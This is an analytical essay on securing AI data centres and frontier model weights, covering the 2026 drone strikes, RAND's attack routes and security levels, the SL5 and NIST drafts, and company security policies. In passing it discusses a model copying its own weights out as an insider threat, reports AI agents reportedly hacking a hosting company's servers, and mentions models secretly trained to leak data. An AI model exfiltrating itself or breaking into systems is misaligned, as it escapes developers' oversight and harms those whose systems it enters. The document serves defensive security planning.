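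American researchers have mostly called for more protection. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that data centres are especially vulnerable because they are very large, cannot move and have tightly integrated systems. He adds that no cloud company can reasonably promise its Gulf customers that the disruption will not happen again. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. In November, in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, Rajic (2026) urged policymakers to consider protecting the buildings that house the data.

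### A training site in a country at peace

Suppose a planner is responsible for a large site that trains frontier AI models in a country that is not at war. The site differs from those that Iran, Russia and Ukraine hit in several ways:

| | Sites struck in 2026 | Frontier training site in a country at peace |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The armed forces of an enemy at war | Spies, criminals, insiders or violent opponents of AI; a foreign military mainly if war breaks out |
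| Reach | Within range of the enemy's drones | Possibly an ocean away from any hostile territory |
| Type of facility | Mostly cloud and telecoms sites with many outside customers | A very large number of chips working on a few training runs |
| Kind of loss | Interrupted services, destroyed equipment, some lost data | Months of delay, destroyed chips, stolen model weights |

Distance offers less protection than it used to. PBS reports that Ukrainian strikes on warehouses reached Yekaterinburg, more than 2,000 kilometres from Ukraine's border. Being several hundred kilometres from a hostile country therefore gives a site in central Europe little protection, though a site in Tennessee is less exposed to such strikes.

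The type of facility matters because a cloud company has to keep its customers' services running constantly, whereas a training run can stop and restart. A developer that has saved a recent copy of the model elsewhere may lose only a few hours of training progress in a strike. Replacing the chips would be much harder. A supercomputer specialist quoted by UA.News pointed to a worldwide backlog of orders for chips and other parts, which would affect an American developer too, even without sanctions.

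The strikes are strong evidence about whether an enemy would attack the site during a war, but weak evidence about whether war will reach the country. The yearly chance of an air strike on the site is roughly the chance that war reaches the country, multiplied by the chance that the enemy then hits the site. Suppose the planner had put these at 1 in 500 and 5 per cent, which gives 1 in 10,000 a year. In both wars of 2026 the combatants deliberately attacked data centres, so the planner might raise the second figure to 40 per cent, which brings the yearly chance to 1 in 1,250. The first figure should hardly change, because a strike on Yandex does not make a war on American soil more likely.

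A planner in the Gulf could reason the same way but start from a 1 in 10 chance of war. The yearly chance of a strike would then rise from 1 in 200 to 1 in 25. Both planners have multiplied their estimates by eight, yet they should spend very different amounts. If a strike would destroy a site worth $30 billion, the expected loss is $24 million a year in the peaceful country and $1.2 billion a year in the Gulf. Defences that halved the damage would be worth up to $12 million and $600 million a year respectively.

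These probabilities are invented, but a more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes an air strike would come only as part of a wider war. A government might attack a training site solely because it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI. The strikes of 2026 are almost no help in judging how likely this is. Martin points out that Russia is far behind the leading AI developers, so Ukraine can't have hit Yandex to win a race to build the best model. Because there is no precedent, the planner would have to estimate the chance of such an attack from governments' motives, as in adversarial risk analysis.

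A data centre's own guards could do little against an air strike, so its operator would probably have to leave air defence to the government, as American nuclear plants do, and concentrate on limiting the damage.

### An overdue correction or a distraction

The new attention to drones seems to correct an old mistake. Kleyman (2026), in *The New Front Line*, an article for a data centre trade association, admits that physical security had "lived in the background" for years. An expert quoted by UA.News says that Yandex built its data centres in peacetime without allowing for current threats. The UAE's campus is perhaps the clearest case, because its first phase stands near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base hosts American troops and would have been an obvious target in any war between Iran and the United States, so planners could have seen the danger of building there before any drone strike.

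There is also some evidence that other threats get too little attention. Shah and Feldman (2026), writing six months after the Gulf strikes, warn that American and Chinese companies rent space in the same data centres. A spy could walk in and plant a device near a competitor's machines, a risk they say has gone "virtually unnoticed". A planner busy with air defences might forget this sort of attack. But Shah and Feldman mainly fault a debate that concentrates on chips, and *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* had already criticised neglect in 2025. Neither source shows that drones caused the neglect. Showing that would require comparing how operators divided their security budgets before and after March 2026.

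For sites within easy reach of a likely war, the first reading is much more convincing. Customers lost data because AWS's design did not allow for an attacker who could hit several zones, and Yandex ran short of places to move its customers within days. The owner of a site far from any war could easily do more harm than good by responding to the same strikes with interceptors instead of staff vetting.

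An owner who is unsure which attacks to plan for can begin with measures that work against several kinds of threat. Spare power and cooling, and a tested plan for moving work elsewhere, would help after a fire, a flood or sabotage by an employee as well as after a drone strike. Interceptors help only against attacks from the air. However, backups of model weights need more care than backups of a bank's records. A developer that keeps a second copy in another country could resume work sooner after a strike, but thieves would also have a second place from which to steal the weights.

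## How experts chose the attacks on AI model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 routes to stealing a model's weights, such as through a poorly protected second copy. Hardly any thefts of weights were known, so RAND's researchers asked experts what attackers could do. NRC staff had much the same problem when they created their hypothetical attacker in the 1970s. The study covers only theft, so it includes soldiers seizing a data centre to take the weights but not a drone strike on the building.

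### The panel and its scores

The researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had worked at such companies before. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent in the wider security industry, and two specialised in insiders. RAND lists nobody as a specialist in guarding buildings, although seven of the 38 routes involve physical access to machines. The researchers also drew on academic papers, company and government reports, and news stories.

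They sorted attackers into five classes by skill, numbers, time and money. Then they gave each class a score from 1 to 5 on each route. A score of 1 means that a single attempt has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. Counting up the scores that RAND published gives:

| Class of attacker | Typical operation | Routes with a chance above 20% | Routes with a chance above 80% |
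|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | 15 | 0 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | 29 | 2 |
| States, standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 37 | 9 |
| States, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 38 | 20 |

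The experts began by giving estimates. The researchers turned these into tentative scores, asked the experts to correct them, and then held workshops where the experts could argue face to face. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This saved time, but an expert who didn't comment on a score may have agreed with it or may have known nothing about the subject. RAND published one rounded figure for each score, so readers can't tell whether a 3 means everyone said 3, or half said 1 and half said 5.

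The scores are for an attacker who already wants the weights, so a high score does not mean that anyone is likely to try the attack. In the risk formula, the scores are much closer to vulnerability than to threat.

### How a route got onto the list

RAND listed a route if attackers had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened in secret.

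Theft of poorly protected spare copies easily qualified for inclusion, because a loss from any digital system was enough, even without evidence that an AI company had lost weights this way. RAND cites the theft of a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving troops.

In extraction, an attacker works out a model's weights by studying its answers to a great many questions. RAND had no example of anyone stealing a whole frontier model this way. Researchers had used ordinary customer access to recover one part of the weights of several OpenAI models, but only as a demonstration. Extraction therefore probably got onto the list by majority opinion, as RAND says several AI-specific routes did. Only experts who commented on a route counted towards the majority, so if five commented, three were enough to include it. The experts'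 views of extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

RAND listed an attack if there was even one known case of it. An attack without precedent needed the support of a majority of the experts or secret testimony. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the listed routes somewhere. RAND accepted precedent as a reason to list an attack much more readily than the NRC's staff did in 2003. Under a rule like RAND's, the 1987 hang-glider attack alone would have put attackers who enter a plant by air on the NRC's list.

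The condition about secret cases helps correct a bias in the public record. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. However, outsiders cannot check this testimony, and requiring several witnesses helps only if they did not all learn of the case from the same source.

The rule could only admit routes that someone proposed, and the 38 do not include a model copying its own weights out of the data centre. Thiergart (2025) argues in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that defenders should treat advanced AI systems as a new kind of insider, because such systems may pursue aims their developers did not intend. In 2024 this route had no precedent, so it would have needed a majority to be included. It now has a partial precedent. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable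 to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into another company is different from a model copying out its own weights, but RAND accepted analogies about as loose, such as using an attack on a Ukrainian nuclear plant as an example for the military seizure of a data centre.

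Precedent also affected the scores. The researchers disregarded any opinion that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that criminals could not do something they had already done several times. This is sensible, but it can only correct scores that are too low, because a lack of known cases does not prove a high score wrong, especially if most cases stay secret.

### What the strongest attackers can do

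The panel gave a top-priority state operation a better than 80 per cent chance of success on 20 of the 38 routes, including all five that work through people, such as bribery, extortion and planting a spy as a job applicant. The lowest scores for this class, between 20 and 40 per cent, were for building a secret weakness into a security product and for seizing a site by military force. RAND thinks an army could seize a site without much difficulty but would probably provoke heavy retaliation, and the scores take into account whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead. Attackers may no longer be reluctant once a war has started, so the score for seizure is a poor guide for a site in the Gulf.

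Nine attack routes (eight, according to RAND's text) get the lowest score for criminals and insiders but a higher score for states. They include planting job applicants and picking up signals that leak from equipment, such as electrical noise. A company that has defended itself only against criminals may have no defence against any of the nine.

RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic protection, and it counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore does not mean that a state has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a leading AI company's weights. If a theft takes three steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole operation works about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A state that makes two independent attempts will succeed at least once about 76 per cent of the time.

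The experts disagreed most about the scores most relevant here. Their opinions converged for the three weaker classes of attacker but varied much more for states. The experts also differed widely on physical access, supply chains and approaches to employees, and much less on ordinary hacking. The highest scores for bribery and planted applicants therefore deserve less confidence than those for exploiting software flaws, although the experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

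### From scores to security levels

RAND then defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login checks with more than a password; standard cloud protections |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
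| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use; eight layers |

Insiders first come in at SL3, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks for a company that stops at SL2.

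The researchers initially assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers had a better than 20 per cent chance of succeeding by the route it blocks. Small differences in the experts' estimates can therefore move a defence up or down a level. For example, the panel gave crime syndicates at most a 20 per cent chance of planting a job applicant, which points to SL4 for defences against this attack, whereas an estimate of 25 per cent would have pointed to SL3. The researchers then adjusted the levels after further talks with the experts.

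Experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The advice on SL1 and SL2 is therefore fairly firm, but SL5 is a best guess because nobody had built such a system.

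### Why research ideas are harder to protect

RAND has since applied the method to the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to build. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) kept the five classes of attacker, the nine categories of attack and the idea of five levels, but listed 44 attack routes. They count 38 of these as inherited and six as new, although only about 30 of the 2024 routes reappear under the same or similar names. Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers, does not reappear.

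The test for listing an attack route relies less on precedent than the 2024 test did. A route qualifies if it is feasible, whether or not there has been a real case, if it brings an attacker closer to the ideas, and if it calls for different defences from the other routes. The last condition helps planners because variations on one break-in would lengthen the list without changing the defences they build.

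Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten in writing. They judged whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A middle score could therefore mean that the experts were evenly split on whether an attack would work. In 2024 the same score meant that an attack had about a 50 per cent chance of working, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

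A frontier model's weights are easier to guard than the ideas behind it because they fill terabytes and few people need to handle them directly. A connection limited to one megabyte per second would take 23 days to carry two terabytes, but it could carry a ten-kilobyte page of code in a hundredth of a second. Ideas may also be in documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and a researcher can reveal one in a short conversation. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Workshop participants pointed out that someone could have overheard the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on a telephone call.

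Several of the new routes consist of watching or talking, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting a researcher to talk at a conference, or learning from a former employee. The panel evidently had older attacks in mind as well as recent ones. For hidden microphones, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a listening device concealed in a carved seal that the Soviet Union gave to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945. The Americans did not find the device until 1952.

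The choice of experts mattered more. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from intelligence work mostly thought them essential for defending against states. The choice of panel therefore partly determines which attacks are chosen. The workshop's scheme for sorting notes had a heading for misaligned AI systems that take data out, but the final list has no separate route for them. It does include coding assistants that reveal restricted code to unauthorized staff, and models that an attacker has secretly trained to leak information.

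Protecting ideas from states would also disrupt a company more. At the highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban remote work on the most sensitive ideas, restrict researchers' travel, and provide living quarters on site.

### What thieves are known to have taken

RAND knew of one clear case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. Meta's model leaked in 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of its model in January 2024. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers and Mistral had shared its own with early customers, so neither leak seems to have involved a break-in.

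Insiders have also taken trade secrets. Thiergart describes a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 indictment of a man who uploaded a large technology company's proprietary information and left to start his own firm. The two are almost certainly the same person, so a register of losses should count them as one case. These losses support the panel's concern about people with legitimate access, and they fit SL3 much better than SL5.

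Distillation is harder to reconcile with the scores. The panel gave crime syndicates and standard state operations a 20 to 40 per cent chance of succeeding with it, and top-priority state operations a 40 to 60 per cent chance. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six Chinese AI companies had used distillation on a large scale to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Companies do not usually keep up a campaign that fails most of the time, so the panel's scores may be too low.

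The panel may still have answered its question correctly, because RAND was scoring progress towards the weights or a close equivalent, and a distilled model can be useful without matching the original. RAND also marked distillation as an attack that could change very rapidly. But a planner who left distillation off the list because the copies are imperfect would be unprepared for what these six companies reportedly did.

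None of these cases is a known theft of frontier weights by a foreign intelligence service, but that is very weak evidence that no such theft has happened. If nine out of ten such thefts stayed secret for years, the chance of hearing nothing would be 90 per cent after one theft and still 73 per cent after three. The record of known attacks is therefore of little use to planners deciding whether to prepare for top-priority state operations.

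### Whether to defend against the strongest states

Some people think AI companies should not try to stop attacks on their model weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, sets out the reasoning of these "security doomers" before disagreeing with it. They argue that an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. The sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant with the Stuxnet computer worm reportedly cost about $1 billion, and no ordinary company could expect to withstand an attack on that scale. The summary of *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, makes the similar point that computer systems have millions of components, about 98 per cent of which their owners have never heard of.

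The doomers' stronger argument is that security slows research. Limiting access to weights and ideas leaves fewer people to work on each problem, and researchers who dislike the rules may leave for a competitor. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. Suppose a company has a four-month lead and would lose all of it in a theft. If security slows research by 10 per cent, the company loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so the security is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 30 percentage points (1.2 / 4). If security slows research by 50 per cent, the company loses six months a year, more than it would lose in the theft.

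That calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. Whoever steals a model can strip out its safeguards, as Thiergart points out, and the developer can no longer see what people do with it. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because it oversees the system Claude runs on, but it could not ban anyone from using a stolen copy. A company bears only part of this harm, and may bear none if the public never learns of the theft, so a company that counts only its own losses will undervalue strong security. This is a good reason for governments to pay for some of that security.

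Brundage responds to the doomers by proposing to protect fewer things well. He thinks most research ideas are so easy to remember and repeat that keeping a large share of them secret would cost too much. Weights are different because almost nobody needs direct access to them. A developer could keep them in something like a vault and let only approved kinds of data in and out, at a limited speed. He would do this only for the few models that need it, and have companies and governments share the cost of developing the technology.

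Some of RAND's experts called speed limits an extremely useful defence, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. But the experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step, though it was not ready for large-scale use in 2024. It uses special hardware to protect data even while a computer is working on it. Brundage wants much more money for developing and testing it.

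Brundage gives two examples to show that strong security can work, but both are less reassuring than he suggests. The first is that thieves have not stolen a nuclear weapon and bombed New York. Guards would notice a missing warhead much sooner than a developer would notice copied weights. The second is that companies routinely protect the secret keys behind secure websites, but their record is mixed. RAND describes how intruders at Comodo and DigiNotar, two of the companies that vouch for websites, issued false certificates in 2011. The DigiNotar breach exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. At Comodo, the attacker got in through a reseller's account. A vault for weights would have the same problem if the staff and suppliers who use it were easier to attack than the vault.

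How much a thief would gain also matters. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A state prepared to spend $1 billion could have paid for at least five such training runs, if it had the chips and the know-how. But training costs have been rising, and a state that reuses its spies and hacking tools pays much less than $1 billion for each extra theft.

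Freely downloadable models reduce what an attacker gains by stealing model weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some leading closed models at certain tasks. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the stolen one, the thief gains only the difference in capability, and perhaps only for some months. A few months could still be decisive if the stolen model speeds up AI research.

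Thiergart makes a case for SL5 based on sabotage rather than theft. She expects rivals to have strong reasons to sabotage each other once AI systems do much of AI research, even if their models are equally good and there is nothing to steal. Many defences against a state trying to copy the weights would also hinder one trying to corrupt them. She helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, which has since drafted a standard. In May 2025 she estimated that most leading AI companies were only finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She also accepts much of the doomers' argument about the burdens of security: government clearances are too slow for the industry, extreme secrecy between teams would reduce productivity too much, and engineers do not want to move to the desert.

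The argument for defending against top states is therefore convincing for the weights of the few most capable models, while they are well ahead of anything a thief could download instead, but weak for older models and most ideas. An ordinary company should finish SL3 before spending heavily on SL5, since people who already had access committed all the publicly known leaks and insider thefts. But secure buildings and staff vetting take years, so a company that expects to have one of the most capable models cannot wait until a state is caught stealing one.

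## Which attacks AI security standards and company policies cover

RAND's five levels match defences to attackers, but they are too general to build a data centre from. In 2026 several groups wrote more detailed documents, and each had to decide which attacks to include. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of rules for RAND's highest level. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a draft published in July for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. In February the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, had compared existing standards with the needs of AI training sites in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). AI companies also publish policies, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's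 *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Document | Attacks or attackers covered | Left out or put off |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft | Top-priority state operations to steal or corrupt models, or stop their use | Measures aimed specifically at AI models that misbehave |
| NIST draft | Attacks on the computing systems | Site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain, staff |
| Gap analysis of existing standards | States and sophisticated insiders, at training sites with one owner and one tenant | Shared sites; sites that only run finished models |
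| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | Most thieves who do not work for a state | Targeted state operations and, since May 2025, all sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI's framework | Insiders, and outsiders in general | Any statement of which outsiders |

### How the choice of attack changes the building

The SL5 draft assumes an attacker from RAND's top class, with an effort comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that these experts are years ahead of public knowledge and can use access their state has built up over decades. They mainly consider attacks on a company close to automating AI research. They argue that such a company's models are worth more for in-house research than for what customers pay, so a rival state has strong reasons to steal the models or stop the company from using them.

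Thiergart and colleagues began with the defences that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, rather than with the most likely attacks. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Starting with the slowest defences is sensible when nobody can estimate how likely each attack is, because a company that learns of a new threat can post more guards within weeks but cannot easily put shielding inside the walls of a data hall that is already running.

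The draft's rules for the building borrow from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle secrets. Machines on the protected network stand in "Red Zones", which have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding that stops signals leaking from the equipment, and no wireless devices. Red Zones have windows only where a safety code requires them. People enter through a small lobby with interlocking doors, and at least two cleared staff must be present at all times.

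The number of ICD 705 rules that apply depends on which attacks the owner is planning for. Thiergart and colleagues distinguish owners who plan mainly for theft of model weights and encryption keys from those who also plan for sabotage, misbehaving AI or theft of research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, helps protect research ideas but adds little protection for weights.

Guards' response times are another example. The rules allow guards 5 minutes to answer an alarm where people leave secret material out, and 15 minutes where they lock it in approved containers. A 15-minute response may catch a thief but be too late to stop a saboteur, so an owner who fears sabotage would need stronger doors or guards posted closer to the machines.

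Defences against theft can make a site more vulnerable to destruction. Under the draft, machines with direct access to the weights belong in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave means staff have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. An owner worried about a fire or an air strike would want recent copies in several places. The draft allows this, but every building must meet all the SL5 rules, so a copy in a second building needs its own shielded rooms and vetted staff.

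A drive holding two terabytes that arrives after six hours matches a connection of about 93 megabytes a second, which is fast enough for a daily backup. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that the restriction may prevent sites in different cities from training one model together.

The draft's list of attack routes includes physical intrusion, insiders, tampered supplies, hacking, leaking signals and data designed to mislead an AI system. It omits air strikes, although Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the same month. Nuclear regulators explicitly leave defense against such attacks to the government, but when a list omits an attack, nobody may be responsible for defending against it.

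The list includes some attacks that nobody can reliably stop. Companies are supposed to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for material planted to corrupt a model, but Thiergart and colleagues say the best available screening is not good enough against skilled attackers. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. According to the draft, chip makers do not design the security features of commercial AI chips to withstand physical attacks on the hardware, and new features take years to develop.

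SL5 may therefore arrive too late for the situation it is meant for, and the group behind the draft expects it to unless companies change course. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

### What general standards miss

Many data centres follow security standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which auditors use to assess companies of all kinds. The Foundation for American Innovation compared these and several NIST standards with a site that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training, though many of their measures still apply.

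The standards miss checkpoints, for example. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, which operators keep as a backup so they can restart after a fault. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has stolen the model itself. The Foundation wants companies to protect checkpoint storage as carefully as their most sensitive systems.

Network defences usually inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a site, but training also sends an enormous volume of traffic between the chips inside, which ordinary tools may be too slow to inspect. The Foundation also worries about the small controllers that let staff restart and update servers remotely, because an intruder who takes over their part of the network could spread through the whole cluster.

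Lost computing time can make an alarm too expensive to investigate. Suppose a site costs $200,000 an hour to run, and staff must pause training for a day to check whether someone has tampered with the model, at a cost of $4.8 million. If one alarm in 100 is real, and a real attack would do $200 million of damage, ignoring an alarm costs $2 million on average. The operator would save money by continuing to train, and a patient attacker could hide among the false alarms. A three-hour check would cost only $600,000 and would be worth making every time. The Foundation recommends that companies write response plans for such cases in advance.

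It also recommends adding AI-specific rules to existing standards instead of writing new standards. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft this way, as a supplement to NIST's general catalogue of security measures.

NIST is building on its earlier work too, but the draft by Guo and Tomlinson is much narrower. They compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and look for threats that NIST's existing security guidance for supercomputers misses. They cover the systems for logging in, managing the site, computing and storing data. They leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project.

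Splitting up the work is reasonable, since few people are experts on both server software and physical security. But an attack can involve both. Someone who interferes with the cooling can stop the computers without breaking into any of them, and a dishonest technician may have access to both the building and the servers. Planners will need scenarios that combine the two projects, just as the IAEA asks nuclear sites to include combined cyber and physical attacks in theirs.

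The NIST draft's wording could also mislead people. After explaining the draft's limits, Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment. If the final version keeps this wording, a company could truthfully claim to follow NIST's guidance on AI data centres without having done anything to secure its perimeter.

Responsibility is also divided where several companies share a site. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, explains that the NIST draft divides responsibility among operators, tenants and model owners, but gives more detail on what operators should do. This could leave a gap if a tenant assumes the operator checks everyone who enters the hall, while the operator checks only its own staff.

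NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September, and its later guidance may consider a wider range of attackers. The agenda for NIST's July workshop included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

### How Anthropic changed its list of attackers

Anthropic calls the protections on its most powerful models ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In a 2025 report, Anthropic said the security part protects model weights against attackers who do not work for a state. The company had also set out to protect against ordinary dishonest employees and state programmes that attack many targets at once without singling out Anthropic.

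Anthropic explains changes to its plans in the policy itself and in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic (2026) updated in October:

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, instead of only highly sophisticated ones working for a state | People are more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal it, and few employees could steal it |
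| February 2026 | Separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry | If one company pauses while others continue, the world may be less safe |
| May 2026 | Postponed the first phase of a trial of extreme security from May to September | Fixing many smaller weaknesses first would do more good |
| October 2026 | Added goals for the physical security of data centres | Anthropic is building more of its own sites |

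The change came in May 2025, the same month Anthropic introduced ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, so outsiders may wonder whether the company could have met the broader standard.

Anthropic's reason for the change is stronger for some thefts than for others. The company was mainly concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make biological or chemical weapons. Suppose there is a 20 per cent yearly chance that someone publishes a trick for getting past the safeguards, and that 10,000 people would use it. On average, 2,000 people a year would then get an unguarded model. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a skilled insider steals the model and shares it with nine accomplices, theft adds only 0.1 people to that average.

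But if the insider posts the model online and 200,000 people download it, theft adds another 2,000. The company could block the trick once it knew about it, but could not recall the copies. Anthropic's reasoning therefore depends on thieves keeping the model to themselves, and the 2023 leak of Meta's model is evidence that they may not.

Since February 2026 the Anthropic policy has set out which attackers the industry should resist as models become more capable:

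- When models can help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, companies should guard against opportunistic thieves.
- When models can replace the rare experts needed to make new weapons of this kind, companies should be able to resist well-resourced teams.
- When models can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, companies should be able to resist top-tier states and their own insiders, up to and including the chief executive.

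Anthropic suggests security roughly in line with SL4 for the last two cases, but does not promise to reach it regardless of what other companies do.

Thiergart and colleagues chose SL5 for almost the same situation as Anthropic's last case. A company at SL4 could still lose its weights to a state that made the theft a priority. Anthropic partly allows for this by making the level depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible agreement on AI safety. Companies covered by such an agreement would not have to treat each other as threats. But planners would have to judge whether everyone was keeping to the agreement, which could be as hard as judging who might attack.

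Anthropic announced its new goals for physical security less than two weeks after Ukraine's first drone strike on Yandex. The drone strikes may have prompted the goals, but a company that builds more data centres needs better physical security whether or not anyone has attacked one recently. As with the shoe rule at American airports, inferring the cause from the date alone could be wrong.

Anthropic's trial of extreme security also shows how planners can neglect a scenario without removing it from their list. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company planned to simulate isolated networks on a very small scale, along with matching physical controls. By October it had built test environments to measure how much isolation slows work, but it had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work".

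In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. This is a serious objection to the SL5 draft, which requires an isolated network. By October, however, Anthropic planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

OpenAI's framework describes defences in more detail than attackers. OpenAI encrypts weights, requires several people to approve access to them, and uses access controls and inspections to protect the buildings that house them. It also screens staff and restricts where its models can send data. The framework's security section mentions only one specific group of attackers, insiders.

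OpenAI cites its ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 audits, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that these standards, among others, were not designed for AI training. Outsiders cannot tell from the certificate or the audits whether OpenAI's defences would stop a foreign intelligence service, though this does not mean the defences are weak.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of OpenAI's earlier policy wanted the company to state, as Anthropic does, which attackers it plans to resist and which it does not. A general statement that a company cannot yet stop top-priority state operations would inform governments and customers of the remaining risks while giving a capable state little new information. There is still a good argument for keeping some details secret, and Anthropic removes parts of its roadmap before publication to avoid helping attackers.

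OpenAI also uses its framework as the public summary required by the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code, published in July 2025, commit to setting a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, but each company decides which other attackers to expect. A company could name these other attackers in the full document it gives to regulators and leave them out of the public summary.

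Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is one of twelve company policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation group METR. In the framework's 2025 version, Google DeepMind matched its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels, so readers can look up the class of attacker each level is meant to stop.

Researchers outside the companies are often more direct. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, names China and Russia as likely attackers, covers both theft and sabotage, and warns that data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attacks.

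### Starting with the loss

Planners can also start with the losses an owner cannot accept and consider the means of attack later. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe an exercise that did this for an AI data centre facing a state attacker. They adapted STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which safety engineers use to find how a system could cause harm even if every part works as intended.

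Suppose the unacceptable loss is that a copy of the weights leaves the building. Planners would first list the steps in the site's work, such as bringing in data, training the model and sending out results. They would then remove everything those steps do not need. If nobody in the data hall needs to browse the web, for example, they would remove the connection instead of buying software to monitor it. Next they would set constraints on what remained, such as requiring two people to approve each file before it leaves the hall. They would then repeat the process in more detail.

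Comer and Young's team made five main design decisions. Their data centre could tolerate delays and interruptions. It would run fixed software with no networking, on custom equipment built for one purpose. Staff would restrict which physical materials came in, and very few people would work on site. Comer and Young compare it to a factory, and think that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre can improve its security only to a limited extent.

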